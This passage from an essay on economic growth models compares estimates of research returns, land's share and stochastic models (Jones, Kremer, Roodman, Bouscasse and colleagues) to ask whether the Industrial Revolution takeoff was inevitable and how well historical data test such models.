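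With λ and σ at one, B is 1 − D × land's share. If land's share is one third, B is positive only when D is below three, so both estimates imply that population growth would never have accelerated. When D is 3.1, B is −0.03. With Jones's exponent, the formula gives a takeoff after 27,000 years if population growth starts at a particular rate in 25,000 BC. Starting from the same rate with B at −0.03, population would have grown about fivefold by 2000, to some 18 million people living no better than their ancestors.

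This conclusion depends on small choices, though. College became much more common over the period, so the average graduate may have become less talented. The pay of an equally able researcher would then have risen faster than graduates' average earnings, and the number of researchers would have grown more slowly than it seems. To allow for this, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, add one percentage point a year to wage growth, and D falls to 2.5. When they instead divide research spending by national output per person, D is 2.6. In the table, the ratio λ ÷ (1 − φ) is how much a 1 percent rise in the number of searchers eventually raises productivity. B is positive only if this ratio exceeds land's share. All the waits start from the same growth rate as before, 0.0063 percent a year.

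| Estimate | λ ÷ (1 − φ) | B with a land share of 1/3 | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | 2.0 | 1.00 | 16,000 |
| Jones | 1.5 | 0.58 | 27,000 |
| Bloom and colleagues, appendix, faster wage growth | 0.40 | 0.17 | 94,500 |
| Bloom and colleagues, appendix, output per person | 0.38 | 0.13 | 118,000 |
| Bloom and colleagues, published estimate | 0.32 | −0.03 | no takeoff |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2017 version | 0.29 | −0.13 | no takeoff |
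| Erdil and colleagues | 0.25 | negative | no takeoff |

Even with the two favourable modern estimates, the takeoff comes around AD 70,000 or later. A lower land share would bring it forward. Hansen and Prescott's share of 0.3 is enough to make B slightly positive when D is 3.1. With a share of 0.25, the one used for England, B is 0.23 and the wait is 70,000 years. B reaches 0.69 only with a share of 0.1, as in Kremer's example with capital, and the wait is then shorter than in Jones's case. Whether modern research could have produced a takeoff from a Stone Age start thus depends at least as much on how important land is as on how hard ideas are to find.

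#### What the American data can identify

Erdil and colleagues re-estimated the relationship with a statistical model that allows for random changes in productivity. They estimate λ at 1.33 and D at 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. The ratio λ/D is estimated more precisely. If λ is positive, the ratio is 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, which is about one and a half standard errors below the critical value of one third. This is evidence that B is negative, but it is not conclusive.

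The individual exponents are so uncertain because American productivity and the number of researchers both rose steadily from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it hard to distinguish a fast-growing research force with severe diminishing returns from a less important research force with mild ones. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 yearly observations contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would.

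That limits how precisely the estimates can date the takeoff. When σ is one, B can also be written as λ × (1 − land's share ÷ the ratio). The ratio alone determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration also depends on λ. Other evidence on λ is mixed. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses by Neves and Sequeira, which found that a larger stock of ideas makes further growth only slightly harder, while extra research input has strongly diminishing returns. These findings are closer to Jones's choice of values than to a D of three or five.

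Erdil and colleagues also question whether this measure of research drives productivity at all. Their test could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero. Someone who already believes that researchers cause productivity growth can accept that D is large, but Erdil and colleagues think these data only weakly support that belief. The same doubt applies to a test of Jones's φ, since an equation that relates productivity to the wrong input will give the wrong exponent.

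#### More patents, less growth

The newest challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which linked American patents to Census Bureau records on all private firms with employees to study the search for ideas separately from the effect of ideas on growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, which earlier researchers had often relied on, but even there important patents per dollar increased. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 1 percent got 0.26 percent more patents; by the 2010s, it got 0.48 percent more.

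Firms with more new patents also became more productive, and this link did not weaken. But the growth that firms achieved apart from their own patents declined. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, and they list market structure and regulation among other things that can affect growth. They acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, so unpatented ideas could still be getting harder to find.

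In Jones's model, A is whatever raises output, and productivity growth per researcher has fallen whether or not patents have become easier to get. The reason for this decline matters for the date of the takeoff. If the cause is something like modern regulation, a D estimated from American data since the 1930s is no guide to how hard it was to improve a stone axe. If people are running out of easy improvements, the estimate is more relevant, although the exponent need not have been the same when more easy improvements were left.

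### One φ for all of history

Most of the difference between the historical and modern estimates comes from how economists count the people searching for ideas. Kremer treats everyone as a potential inventor, while Bloom and colleagues count only those whom organised research could hire. Kremer's ratio of two is based on modern population growth of 1 percent a year. Erdil and colleagues get 0.27 by similarly dividing productivity growth of 1.41 percent a year by growth in research input of 5.15 percent. Replacing Kremer's 1 percent with 5.15 percent alone lowers his ratio to 0.39.

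Neither count is right for the whole period. In 1800 hardly anyone had a research job, but farmers, millwrights and clockmakers were improving their tools. If paid research partly replaced their tinkering, total search grew more slowly than research budgets, and D is lower than three. Erdil and colleagues make a similar point about young fields, where a narrow count of researchers starts from a small base and so grows much faster than a broad one. But the share of people who search full time has clearly risen, and Kremer's method attributes everything they found to population growth. The ratio is probably between 0.4 and 2. In that range, B is positive at a land share of one third, but the wait varies greatly.

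There is also direct evidence that the exponent changes. Bloom and colleagues measured the productivity of cancer research by its effect on deaths, and found that it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then fell. They suggest that in some fields ideas may become easier to find before they become harder. Their positive estimates of D range from 0.2 for computer chips to 7.2 for one measure of corn yields, and one estimate for cotton is negative. An economy's φ would therefore change as it moved from one field to another, even if φ were constant within each field. Fort and colleagues object that with a separate D for each sector and period the equation can match any data, so a good match hardly tests it.

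Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reconciles steady modern growth with the earlier acceleration without changing φ. The demographic transition ended the acceleration after about 1880, and since then a growing number of researchers has roughly offset diminishing returns to research. This leaves a conflict over the size of those returns, because diminishing returns as strong as Bloom and colleagues estimate would have prevented the acceleration if land's share was one third.

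A φ that fell over time could remove it, but only if the fall came once the takeoff was well under way. With Jones's values and an infinite date of 2000, the formula gives growth in 1800 of 0.86 percent a year for population and 0.29 percent for ideas. If D had jumped to 3.1 in that year, with growth initially unchanged, the acceleration would have ended there. Population would have kept growing at just under 0.9 percent a year, and income would have stayed flat, because ideas would never have reached the 0.67 percent a year needed to outpace population.

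Land could also have become less important at the same time, as Hansen and Prescott's model implies and as Bouscasse and colleagues found for England. If land's share fell to a tenth, ideas would need to grow by only 0.2 percent a year to offset even the fastest population growth. The 0.29 percent growth in ideas in 1800 would then have been enough for income to start rising, even if ideas were as hard to find as Bloom and colleagues estimate.

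## Whether the takeoff was inevitable

The 1999 version of Jones's paper was titled *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* People who ask this may be asking whether living standards had to take off at some time, whether they had to do so around 1800, whether Britain had to come first, or whether growth had to last once it had begun. Someone can answer yes to one of these questions and no to another, for example by believing that a takeoff had to happen eventually but not around 1800.

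None of the models discussed so far can support the claim about Britain, because each simulates only one economy. Their results differ on the other questions.

| Model | Did a takeoff have to come? | Around 1800? | Did growth have to last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Prescott | Yes, if the landless process keeps improving | The modeller chooses the date | Assumed |
| Jones | Yes, if θ is positive | No, the date depends on nearly every parameter | Only while the number of searchers grows |
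| Galor and Weil | Yes, if a growing population keeps speeding up technology | No, the date depends on the parameters | Yes, if technology gets no harder to improve |
| Lucas and Sáenz | Only if farm productivity outruns the dilution of land | Chosen to match Britain | Yes, once parents teach their children |
| Koppl and colleagues | Yes, with probability one | No, the date is an accident | Yes, and it keeps accelerating |

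### Where the verdicts come from

Hansen and Prescott's conclusion that the takeoff was inevitable holds only if S, the productivity of the landless process, keeps growing at a steady rate. Suppose S starts at a tenth of the level at which firms would adopt the process, grows by 10 percent in the first period, and then grows half as fast in each period as in the one before. It rises by only 21 percent in total, and no firm ever adopts the process. Hansen and Prescott take the growth of S as given, so they don't explain why it should continue rather than fade.

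In Jones's model, a positive θ means that population growth speeds up as population rises, until births reach their ceiling. Whether the takeoff is inevitable also depends on the assumption that people never forget ideas. In an economy that takes off after 27,000 years, ideas at first grow by about 0.002 percent a year, or 2 percent in a thousand years. If people also lost one idea in fifty every thousand years, for example because the only band that knew how to build a certain boat died out, the stock of ideas would stop growing. Population would then stop growing too, and the economy would not take off. A higher δ would make a takeoff possible again, but it would be certain only if people gained ideas faster than they lost them, and neither rate has been measured.

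*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) simulates an economy in which technology, capital, population and human capital all wear out or disappear unless people spend part of output on replacing them. These losses can determine whether the economy takes off. The paper compares two runs with no randomness, both starting with population at 1. When the other three start at 0.03117, the economy stagnates for centuries and then explodes around 1800. When they start at 0.03107, about 0.3 percent lower, it never escapes poverty.

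A constant level of output is unstable in that economy unless ideas get harder to find extremely fast. If natural resources have a weight of a tenth in production, D would have to exceed ten for output to be stable, but Roodman gets a D of four from American research data adapted to these equations. An economy slightly above the balancing point keeps growing further from it, while one slightly below it shrinks.

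Galor and Weil's conclusion that the takeoff was inevitable depends on technology improving a little even while nobody educates their children. Otherwise the population would not grow to the size at which the steady state without education disappears.

Lucas and Sáenz state that the escape from stagnation was not inevitable. If population growth catches up with better farming before parents are rich enough to spend time teaching, the economy stagnates again at a modestly higher income. With land's share at 0.4, population growth of 1.6 percent a year would cancel the 0.65 percent productivity growth they assume. If farming improved by only 0.2 percent a year, as Bouscasse and colleagues estimate for England after 1600, population growth of 0.5 percent would be enough, and world population was growing faster than that soon after 1800. Once parents start teaching, however, modern production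 is certain to become profitable in the model.

### Whether growth had to last

Most of these models contain little that could end growth once it has started, but in Jones's model growth slows if population stops growing. If ideas are growing by 1.5 percent a year when the number of searchers becomes constant, that rate takes 133 years to halve with φ at 1/2, and 22 years with D at 3.1, the estimate of Bloom and colleagues. Living standards would keep rising, but more and more slowly.

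Roodman also simulates a takeoff that ends in collapse. In this version, natural resources renew themselves by 0.1 percent a year, and production uses them up. The slow build-up of resources brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Production then exhausts them, and output falls to zero. The simulated people do not change their behaviour as resources run out, which makes the collapse much more likely than it would be in reality. Still, the run is an example of a model producing a takeoff without lasting growth.

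### A takeoff without a special cause

Koppl and colleagues give the most confident verdict. In their model of tinkering, the number of new kinds of goods in each period is

new goods = P × (a₁ × goods + a₂ × pairs + a₃ × triples + a₄ × sets of four),

where P measures how easily tinkering succeeds in general, and the a's, which get smaller from left to right, measure how often each kind of attempt succeeds. Fifty goods can form 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four. A hundred goods can form 4,950 pairs and 3.9 million sets of four. The same process has been at work, they argue, since people began to make tools out of several parts about 300,000 years ago.

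They offer this as an alternative to explanations that rely on something special about Europe or England, such as Calvinism, the institutions that followed England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, or a new respect for commerce. They argue that if tinkering alone leads to a takeoff, no such cause is needed to explain it, and its start in England around 1800 was largely an accident.

Rulers have often robbed or even killed inventors, which might seem to make a takeoff avoidable. Koppl and colleagues retell a Roman story in which a craftsman shows the emperor a cup of unbreakable glass and says nobody else knows how to make it. The emperor has him killed, because such glass would make gold worthless. This behaviour lowers P in the model, but Koppl and colleagues reply that even a very low P eventually leads to a takeoff.

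In the model, the takeoff is inevitable as long as P stays above some minimum and people do not lose goods as fast as they invent them. The equation counts only net additions, which are always positive, so it rules out permanent stagnation from the start. The date depends heavily on P. The wait is inversely proportional to P, so if it lasts 300,000 years, a P that is 1 percent lower adds about 3,000 years. A slightly more tolerant government or a slightly more curious culture could therefore determine when and where the takeoff happened. Koppl and colleagues show that a takeoff does not need a special cause, but the one that took place may still have had one.

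### Rerunning history with chance

Most of these simulations give the same result every time. Roodman also built a model in which chance plays a part, and fitted it to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In simplified form,

growth rate of output = s × Y^B − losses + random shock,

where Y is output, s measures how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and B is the growth exponent. The preferred estimates use data from 10,000 BC to 2019 and give a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. For population alone, B is 0.56, very close to the 0.58 implied by Jones's parameter values and about half of what Kremer found.

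Because B is positive, output in a typical run becomes infinite at a finite date, which Roodman calls an explosion. That date is a rough guide to when a takeoff happens, as in the formula for Jones's economy.

With the fitted values, output grows by about 15 percent on average in the thousand years after 10,000 BC. The shocks typically change output by slightly more than that over the same period, so a thousand years without growth would not be unusual. Such a delay also slows later growth, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. In a post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Roodman plots 20 reruns of history from 10,000 BC. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one rerun, but in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000.

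The median rerun from 10,000 BC explodes in 1527, according to the full study. Putting the preferred estimates into the study's formula for the waiting time gives about 26 percent exploding before AD 1. The table covers a range of dates for this starting point and two later ones.

| Reruns start in | One in ten explode before | Half explode before | One in ten have not exploded by |
|---|---|---|---|
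| 10,000 BC | 1300 BC | AD 1527 | AD 5800 |
| AD 1 | 950 | 1220 | 1620 |
| AD 1000 | 1750 | 1960 | 2280 |

The model's chance of the explosion coming between 1750 and 2250 is about 7 percent when projected from 10,000 BC and about 78 percent when projected from AD 1000. If the model is right, a takeoff in that period was unlikely when farming began but had become likely by the Middle Ages.

These figures probably understate the role of chance. They treat the estimated parameters as exact, although the median date in runs from 10,000 BC has a standard error of more than 3,000 years. The model's shocks are also independent of one another, so a bad century is no more likely after a bad century than after a good one. In the data, good and bad periods cluster, and Roodman's test rejects independence. World population hardly grew for several centuries after AD 200, and only about 1 percent of the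 reruns from AD 1 (the middle row of the table) take as long to explode as the real world, for which the model's projected date is 2047. Clustered shocks would make such a delay less surprising and spread the possible dates more widely.

#### How certain an eventual takeoff was

The preferred estimates make an eventual explosion practically certain. The study puts the chance of no explosion, starting from 10,000 BC, at about 1 in 6 billion, while the Open Philanthropy post gives 1 in 100 million. The difference hardly matters, since both figures are far more precise than the data allow, and the answer changes easily under Roodman's other estimates.

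| Data begin in | Data after 1950 | Starting output ÷ break-even output | Chance of never exploding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BC | Yearly | 0.65 | 98% |
| 1 million BC | Every ten years | 1.1 | 61% |
| 10,000 BC | Yearly | 1.4 | 15% |
| 10,000 BC | Every ten years (preferred) | 23 | About 1 in 6 billion |

Break-even output is the level at which reinvestment just makes up for losses. An economy that starts below it tends to shrink and needs luck to escape decline, while one that starts far above it is almost safe. The rate of loss is at most 0.04 percent a year in all four cases, but growth in the Stone Age was also tiny.

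Roodman has good reasons for the preferred choice of data. Short-term ups and downs in the yearly figures since 1950 can hide the long-term pattern, and the figures from before 10,000 BC are the most speculative. They also go back to a time before language, when a new technique may have spread no faster than its inventor's descendants. But the choice between yearly and ten-yearly data for the recent past should not determine whether people in 10,000 BC had a 15 percent chance of permanent stagnation or none. The 15 percent figure has a standard error of 55 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost any probability.

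### Coal, institutions and culture

Many historians see the takeoff as contingent because it needed a combination of circumstances that might never have come together again, such as coal close to the surface, a government that left inventors alone, and a culture that took practical knowledge seriously. In an extreme case, Stern and colleagues run their model with plentiful wood and slow population growth, and the Industrial Revolution never happens.

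A burst of invention or population growth can evidently fade without turning into a takeoff, and China is the usual historical example. It had a huge population and led the world in many techniques under the Song dynasty, which ended in 1279, but many historians think that invention there slowed afterwards. Its population grew quickly in the eighteenth century, but that growth owed more to new crops than to new machines. Maize and sweet potatoes from the Americas helped because they could grow on poor land.

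The modellers reply that such circumstances affect when and where a takeoff happens, but not whether it does. In Jones's counterfactual run without the twentieth-century rise in the innovation share, the takeoff still happens, but more than 300 years later. From this perspective, the five centuries between Song China and industrial Britain are a short time. If each century had a 5 percent chance that some society would bring together everything a takeoff needs, the chance of a takeoff would be only 23 percent within 500 years but 92 percent within 5,000. The takeoff of 1800 could therefore have been lucky even if an eventual takeoff was nearly certain.

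This reply assumes that history offers many separate attempts. Political division helps provide them, since a ruler who bans a technique in one country cannot ban it in the next. But more attempts do not help if every society faces the same obstacle. If all of them had plenty of wood and slowly growing populations, as in Stern and colleagues' extreme case, nothing would start the switch to coal anywhere.

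Nobody knows whether the chance of an industrial takeoff was 5 percent per century or a hundredth of that. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that it was likely to appear somewhere once conditions were right. But industrialisation spread from Britain so quickly that no other society had time to develop it independently. This single case could mean either that a takeoff was about to happen in several places or that it was a fluke.

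An institution that changes only the date of the takeoff is still a cause of the modern world, in any ordinary sense of the word, if it changes the date by enough. In Jones's model, a permanently lower innovation share since the Stone Age could delay the takeoff by more than 10,000 years. A takeoff in AD 20,000 would still count as inevitable, but only if people survived that long and did not lose what they had learned.

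### What a deterministic simulation can prove

Jones's simulation contains no chance, so it runs from the Stone Age to a takeoff in the same way every time. This does not show that the real takeoff was inevitable. If it did, it would also show that the takeoff had to come in the exact 25-year step in which simulated income starts to climb, and hardly anyone believes that. Whether a takeoff was inevitable, even if its date was not, depends on what happens under other parameter values and other shocks, which a single run cannot show.

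The modellers also chose their parameter values knowing that a takeoff had occurred. Jones fitted δ, and Roodman picked a starting value of 0.03117 so that the explosion would come around 1800. Economists in a world that was still stagnating in 2000 could use Jones's equations with a lower δ and conclude that a takeoff was thousands of years away, or choose values that make θ negative and conclude that it would never come. Either version might fit their history as well as Jones's fits ours. Reproducing the takeoff is therefore evidence that a model's mechanism could have caused one, but not that a takeoff was certain.

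A model that includes chance still has some of this problem, because its parameters come from one history with a known ending. Roodman also fitted the model to the data available up to successive dates. Fitting often failed for early dates, when there were few observations, and the results became stable only around 1500, so an economist in AD 1000 could not have used this method to tell whether a takeoff was coming, even with perfect records.

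In the estimates that begin a million years ago and use yearly data after 1950, only one of 99 plotted reruns ever takes off. Roodman suggests that this could be roughly right, because only people in a history that took off would be around to write papers about it, and they would observe a takeoff however unlikely it had been. Roodman also considers that the model may leave out too much, including how population and income balanced each other in the Malthusian era. This second explanation is more convincing, since the model applies the same parameters before and after language appeared. But the point about observers holds whichever model is right, so the takeoff itself is little evidence of how probable it was.

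Better evidence requires measuring the parameters without using the takeoff. The most important question is whether B was positive before 1800. Modern estimates of returns to research don't settle this, because the answer depends on land's share. Losses of knowledge also matter, but the standard error of Roodman's preferred estimate of them is nearly four times the estimate itself. The case for an inevitable takeoff is therefore reasonable but weaker than the simulations suggest.

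Evidence from a separate history would help more in judging whether the takeoff was inevitable than a model that better fits the history already used. The Americas were cut off from the rest of the world for thousands of years, so their population figures might have shown whether growth also sped up there. Roodman considered fitting the model to the Americas separately, but the figures from before European contact were too few and too uncertain.

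## How far the historical record tests these models

The equation in von Foerster, Mora and Amiot's 1960 article predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has passed with a little over eight billion people alive, but the equation had failed long before then. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and later fell by half, according to Roodman's post for Open Philanthropy.

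The calibrated models do more than fit a curve, but the people who built them also knew the history they were trying to reproduce.

### Why a good fit proves little

Of Jones's two exercises, only the simulation without shocks could have failed to match the population record, and it did fail, producing far too many people. In the second exercise, he chose the innovation share and the shocks to make the simulated population equal the recorded one. With 19 parameters and a free shock for almost every one of the 36 recorded figures, an exact match was certain in advance. If a milder climate rather than invention had made the population grow after 10,000 BC, the second exercise would have matched the record just as well, and the climate's effect would have appeared as a higher innovation share or a series of good shocks.

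Better data would solve only part of this problem, because before the takeoff the exponents affect the acceleration of population growth only through B, and different exponents can give the same B. In the table, σ is 1, land's share is one third, and δ takes whatever value makes both economies start growing at the same rate.

| | Jones's values | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 3/4 | 1 |
| φ | 1/2 | −1/4 |
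| B | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Long-run income growth when population grows 1% a year | 1.17% | 0.47% |

The two economies have the same population throughout the Stone Age and the Middle Ages, so a modeller could not use even a perfect census of the ancient world to choose between the two sets of values. After the takeoff, the same population growth eventually raises income two and a half times as fast in the first economy as in the second.

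A real test of a model is whether it predicts something that its builder did not use in building it and that could have turned out otherwise. Cervellati and colleagues' model of England has modest success on such a test with the path of capital. Lucas and Sáenz's model fails one on family size in poor countries. Researchers can also fit a model to early data and compare its forecasts with later data, or measure a parameter such as land's share from separate evidence. Kremer compared populations that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. Those on larger landmasses tended to have more advanced technology by 1500, and he offered this as further support.

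The modeller also has to state how large a gap between the simulation and the historical record would count against the model. If every gap can be attributed to historical accident, no record can contradict the theory. Most calibrated models have no such threshold. According to Roodman, Kremer was the only earlier researcher to test a model of this kind with proper statistical methods.

### How much of the ancient record is guesswork

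Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC apparently all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Jones used the same series, and that period makes up more than a third of the 27,000 years he simulated.

Some ancient figures have a firmer basis because China and Rome held censuses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many researchers use, defended their figures for early periods but joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky", in a passage quoted in the Open Philanthropy post.

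Figures for ancient output are weaker still. Roodman's series starts at 1.6 billion dollars in 10,000 BC, which is four million people multiplied by 400 dollars, the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimate of subsistence income. Flat income in the distant past is therefore largely an assumption of the data, so reproducing it does not test a model. Roodman's estimates of B for output and for population are also almost the same, as one would expect when the two series contain the same information for most of history.

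Some historical estimates already have a theory built into them. Bouscasse and colleagues could not use Clark's population series for the years before 1540 to estimate English productivity, because Clark had made assumptions about productivity to construct it. They instead used an intermediate step in Clark's work, a population trend based on records from villages and manors. Nobody can do this for 5000 BC, because no such records exist.

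### Smooth acceleration or a break

Garfinkel examined the claim, which goes back to Kremer, that the growth rate of the world economy rose in proportion to its size from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. Growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and considers a one-off transition at least as consistent with the evidence. The most reliable data sets are weak evidence against a long acceleration.

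If the growth rate is proportional to size, B is one. In Roodman's model, any B above zero makes growth hyperbolic, and the estimate of 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC is many standard errors above zero. In Kremer's series, population grew 2.5-fold between AD 1 and 1500. With a B of one, the growth rate should also have risen 2.5-fold, but with a B of 0.55 it should have risen by only about two thirds. Evidence against a 2.5-fold rise therefore does not necessarily rule out the smaller one.

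Roodman's estimate does not settle the dispute either. It is evidence against constant growth, which Garfinkel does not defend. An economy that grew by 0.04 percent a year until 1750 and by 3 percent a year from then on would also produce a positive estimate of B, because it grew faster when it was larger.

Distinguishing a long acceleration from a single break requires figures for growth before about 1500, which are the least reliable. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended smooth acceleration in a reply to Garfinkel, accepts this and notes that the apparent acceleration after AD 1 depends on a population estimate for that year that could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. The table shows how such an error would change Kremer's figures.

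| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million (1.5 times Kremer's figure) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

An error of 36 percent is enough to remove the acceleration, and a slightly larger one turns it into a slowdown.

Christiano still thinks smooth acceleration is more likely. Once the bad data are discarded, people have to rely on what they already had reason to believe, and he finds continued acceleration a simpler assumption than constant growth within each of three eras of foraging, farming and industry. A three-era model needs a separate growth rate for each era, so it has more parameters to fit the data. It also fits poorly after 1500, when the figures are most reliable. In Kremer's series, population growth was still rising between 1800 and the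 1960s, which supports Christiano on this point.

The two sides also disagree about radiocarbon evidence. Archaeologists can estimate changes in population from the number of remains dated to each period. Christiano doubts that this works when people are changing how they live, since farmers and foragers leave different things behind. He adds that the supposed breaks in these data come at different times in different regions, which is what random fluctuations around a steady acceleration would look like.

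One version of the opposing view does not require a new cause for each era. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as the sum of several exponential processes. As Roodman describes it, all of them were present from the start, but the faster ones began so small that they took much longer to become visible. Hansen and Prescott's landless process also improves steadily for centuries before anyone finds it profitable.

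#### The nineteenth century as a surprise

In the Open Philanthropy post, Roodman also tested how well the hyperbolic model predicts later output. Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths from there to 1820. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of them. Roodman then added the 1820 figure and repeated the procedure for 1870, and later for 1913. Both times the recorded figure was above the 90th percentile.

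If the model were right, the 14 results of this kind that Roodman plots, from 1600 to 2019, should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. The chance of finding three neighbouring results above 90 percent anywhere among them would be only about 1 percent. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. The results since 1990 are too low, because the world economy has grown more slowly than the model predicts from earlier history.

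This is better evidence for a break than anything in the ancient figures, but it does not show that growth was constant before 1700 or identify the cause. A switch to landless production would produce a burst like this, and the spread of schooling might too, if it came early enough. Jones's model can also allow for a break if the innovation share rises abruptly, but population would then explain less of the takeoff. The recent slowdown is easier to reconcile with his model, in which smaller families eventually end the acceleration, whereas Roodman's equation has no such limit.

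Holden Karnofsky used the pattern of long acceleration in a series of essays, yet his *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, describes the data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit. That seems fair for the world as a whole, but world totals can hide breaks. If growth jumped suddenly in Britain, then in Belgium, then in Germany and Japan, the sum could look like a smooth acceleration. A long record from one country is more useful for detecting such jumps, and England has the best one.

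### When English productivity began to rise

Bouscasse and colleagues start from the wage that an employer can afford to pay when land is fixed:

wage = constant × productivity × (land ÷ workers)^α

The exponent α measures how quickly wages fall as more people share the land. The Black Death provides a way to estimate it, because the plague killed a large part of the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. Comparing the changes in wages and population between 1340 and 1360 gives an α of 0.70. Halving the population should then raise wages by 62 percent, and any larger rise means productivity has grown.

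This gives a productivity estimate for each decade from the wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, which are among the best-measured series for so long a period. A fuller version of the model adds capital, recurring plagues and the response of population to income. It also allows for errors in the data and for changes in the importance of land and capital after 1760.

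In this method, average productivity growth can change twice. Bouscasse and colleagues fixed one change at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the date of the other from the data, within the range 1550 to 1800. The most likely date is 1600. In the simple version of the model, there is a 60 percent chance that the change came before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it came before 1680, so a later start is possible. The probability of 1600 is higher in the fuller versions.

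The next table compares their main estimates with the short formula for hyperbolic population growth. The two right-hand columns assume that population would have become infinite in 2000, that land's share is one third and that income stays constant, so they only approximate what the models would predict.

| Period | Estimated productivity growth per decade | 95% range | Formula with Jones's B of 0.58 | Formula with Kremer's B of 1 |
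|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | −1 to 1% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 1 to 4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 3 to 8% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

At first sight, Jones's values fit fairly well, falling within the range in the two later periods and at its edge in the first. Zero productivity growth in England before 1600 is also compatible with the slow progress Kremer had in mind. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that world population growth between 1200 and 1500 required productivity to grow by only 0.4 percent per decade, which is too slow to distinguish from zero using English wages.

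However, the agreement depends on land's share in production. Bouscasse and colleagues' own estimate of that share before industrialisation is 0.54. Using 0.54 instead of one third in the formula, with Jones's other values unchanged, doubles predicted productivity growth before 1600 to 2 percent per decade, which is outside the range.

The size of the jump in productivity growth after 1800, and so the evidence for a break in 1810, also depends partly on how the production function treats land. If the weights of land and capital stay constant, as the weight of land does in Jones's model, the estimates for the three periods become 0, 3 and 16 percent per decade. The last figure would mark a sharp break and is far above either prediction. Jones's lower land share would reduce it, because population growth then holds wages down less, so a smaller rise in productivity is enough to explain them.

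#### Which view the dates favour

The timing of England's productivity growth is hard to explain by the country's own population and ideas alone. England had about as many people in 1630 as in 1300, yet productivity began to grow in the seventeenth century and had not grown in the fourteenth. The explanation has to include ideas from a larger area, as it does in Kremer's and Jones's interpretations. The timing is also easier to explain if something besides population changed. Printing with movable type, for example, spread across Europe after 1450, made books much cheaper and helped to raise English literacy. In Jones's equations, it would count as an increase in the productivity of search.

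Jones suggests that stronger property rights raised the innovation share. Many economists trace such a change to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament more power over the Crown. In Bouscasse and colleagues' simple model, however, productivity in 1680 was already 34 percent above its 1600 level, and its growth hardly changed afterward, from 4.2 percent per decade in the forty years before 1680 to 4.5 percent between 1680 and 1810. The revolution may have helped sustain growth, but it probably did not start it. Property rights that developed gradually over earlier centuries remain a possible cause.

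Landless production fits the nineteenth century well, but it cannot explain growth that began around 1600 if firms adopted it in the eighteenth century, as they do in the 2020 simulation of England. The estimated weight of land in production fell from 0.54 in 1760 to 0.29 in 1860, and energy from coal in England and Wales rose from 84 petajoules in 1700 to 1,689 in 1850. The fall in land's weight also meant that productivity growth raised wages far more. In one version of the model, productivity growth of 6 percent per decade would eventually raise wages fourfold at land's pre-industrial weight and nineteenfold at its 1860 weight.

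The evidence is most limited on schooling and family size. The estimates end in 1870, just as English births began to fall. Rising literacy in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries could mean that skills mattered earlier than school records suggest, but it could equally have spread ideas without changing how parents raised their children. The timing of growth in England is most consistent with a mixture of causes, with better knowledge starting growth around 1600 and the move away from land speeding it up two centuries later.

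Bouscasse and colleagues' results also weaken a familiar objection to Malthusian models. Historians have cited long periods of prosperity in ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic as evidence against the claim that population growth cancels every gain in income. In pre-industrial England, half of a plague's effect on wages remained after 116 years in one version of the model and after 354 years in another. A Malthusian economy can therefore stay prosperous for centuries before wages fall back, which makes incomes over a century or two a much weaker test of the theory.

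### What Jones predicted for the years after 2000

Jones also ran the model forward, which gave a world population of about 25.8 billion in 2100 and a growth rate of consumption per person that kept rising until about 2125. These are real predictions, because nobody could fit the model to future events.

Jones's population forecast looks far too high. The United Nations (2024) expects population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and to be about 10.2 billion in 2100. Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an Austrian news report from July, still gave the same forecast for the peak. Jones's figure for 2100 is two and a half times the UN's. The UN can be wrong too, but its errors have been much smaller. Its present figure for 2100 is 700 million, or 6 percent, below what it expected a decade ago.

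Population would have to grow by an average of 1.6 percent a year to rise from the 5.3 billion that Jones used for 2000 to 25.8 billion. Actual growth had fallen to about 1 percent by 2020, and United Nations projections imply an average of 0.3 percent between 2024 and 2100.

The birth equation is mainly responsible. In it, births fall as wages rise but never quite reach a fixed minimum. Once people are far above subsistence, the equation reduces to

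births above the minimum = constant × wage^(−(1 − γ) ÷ η).

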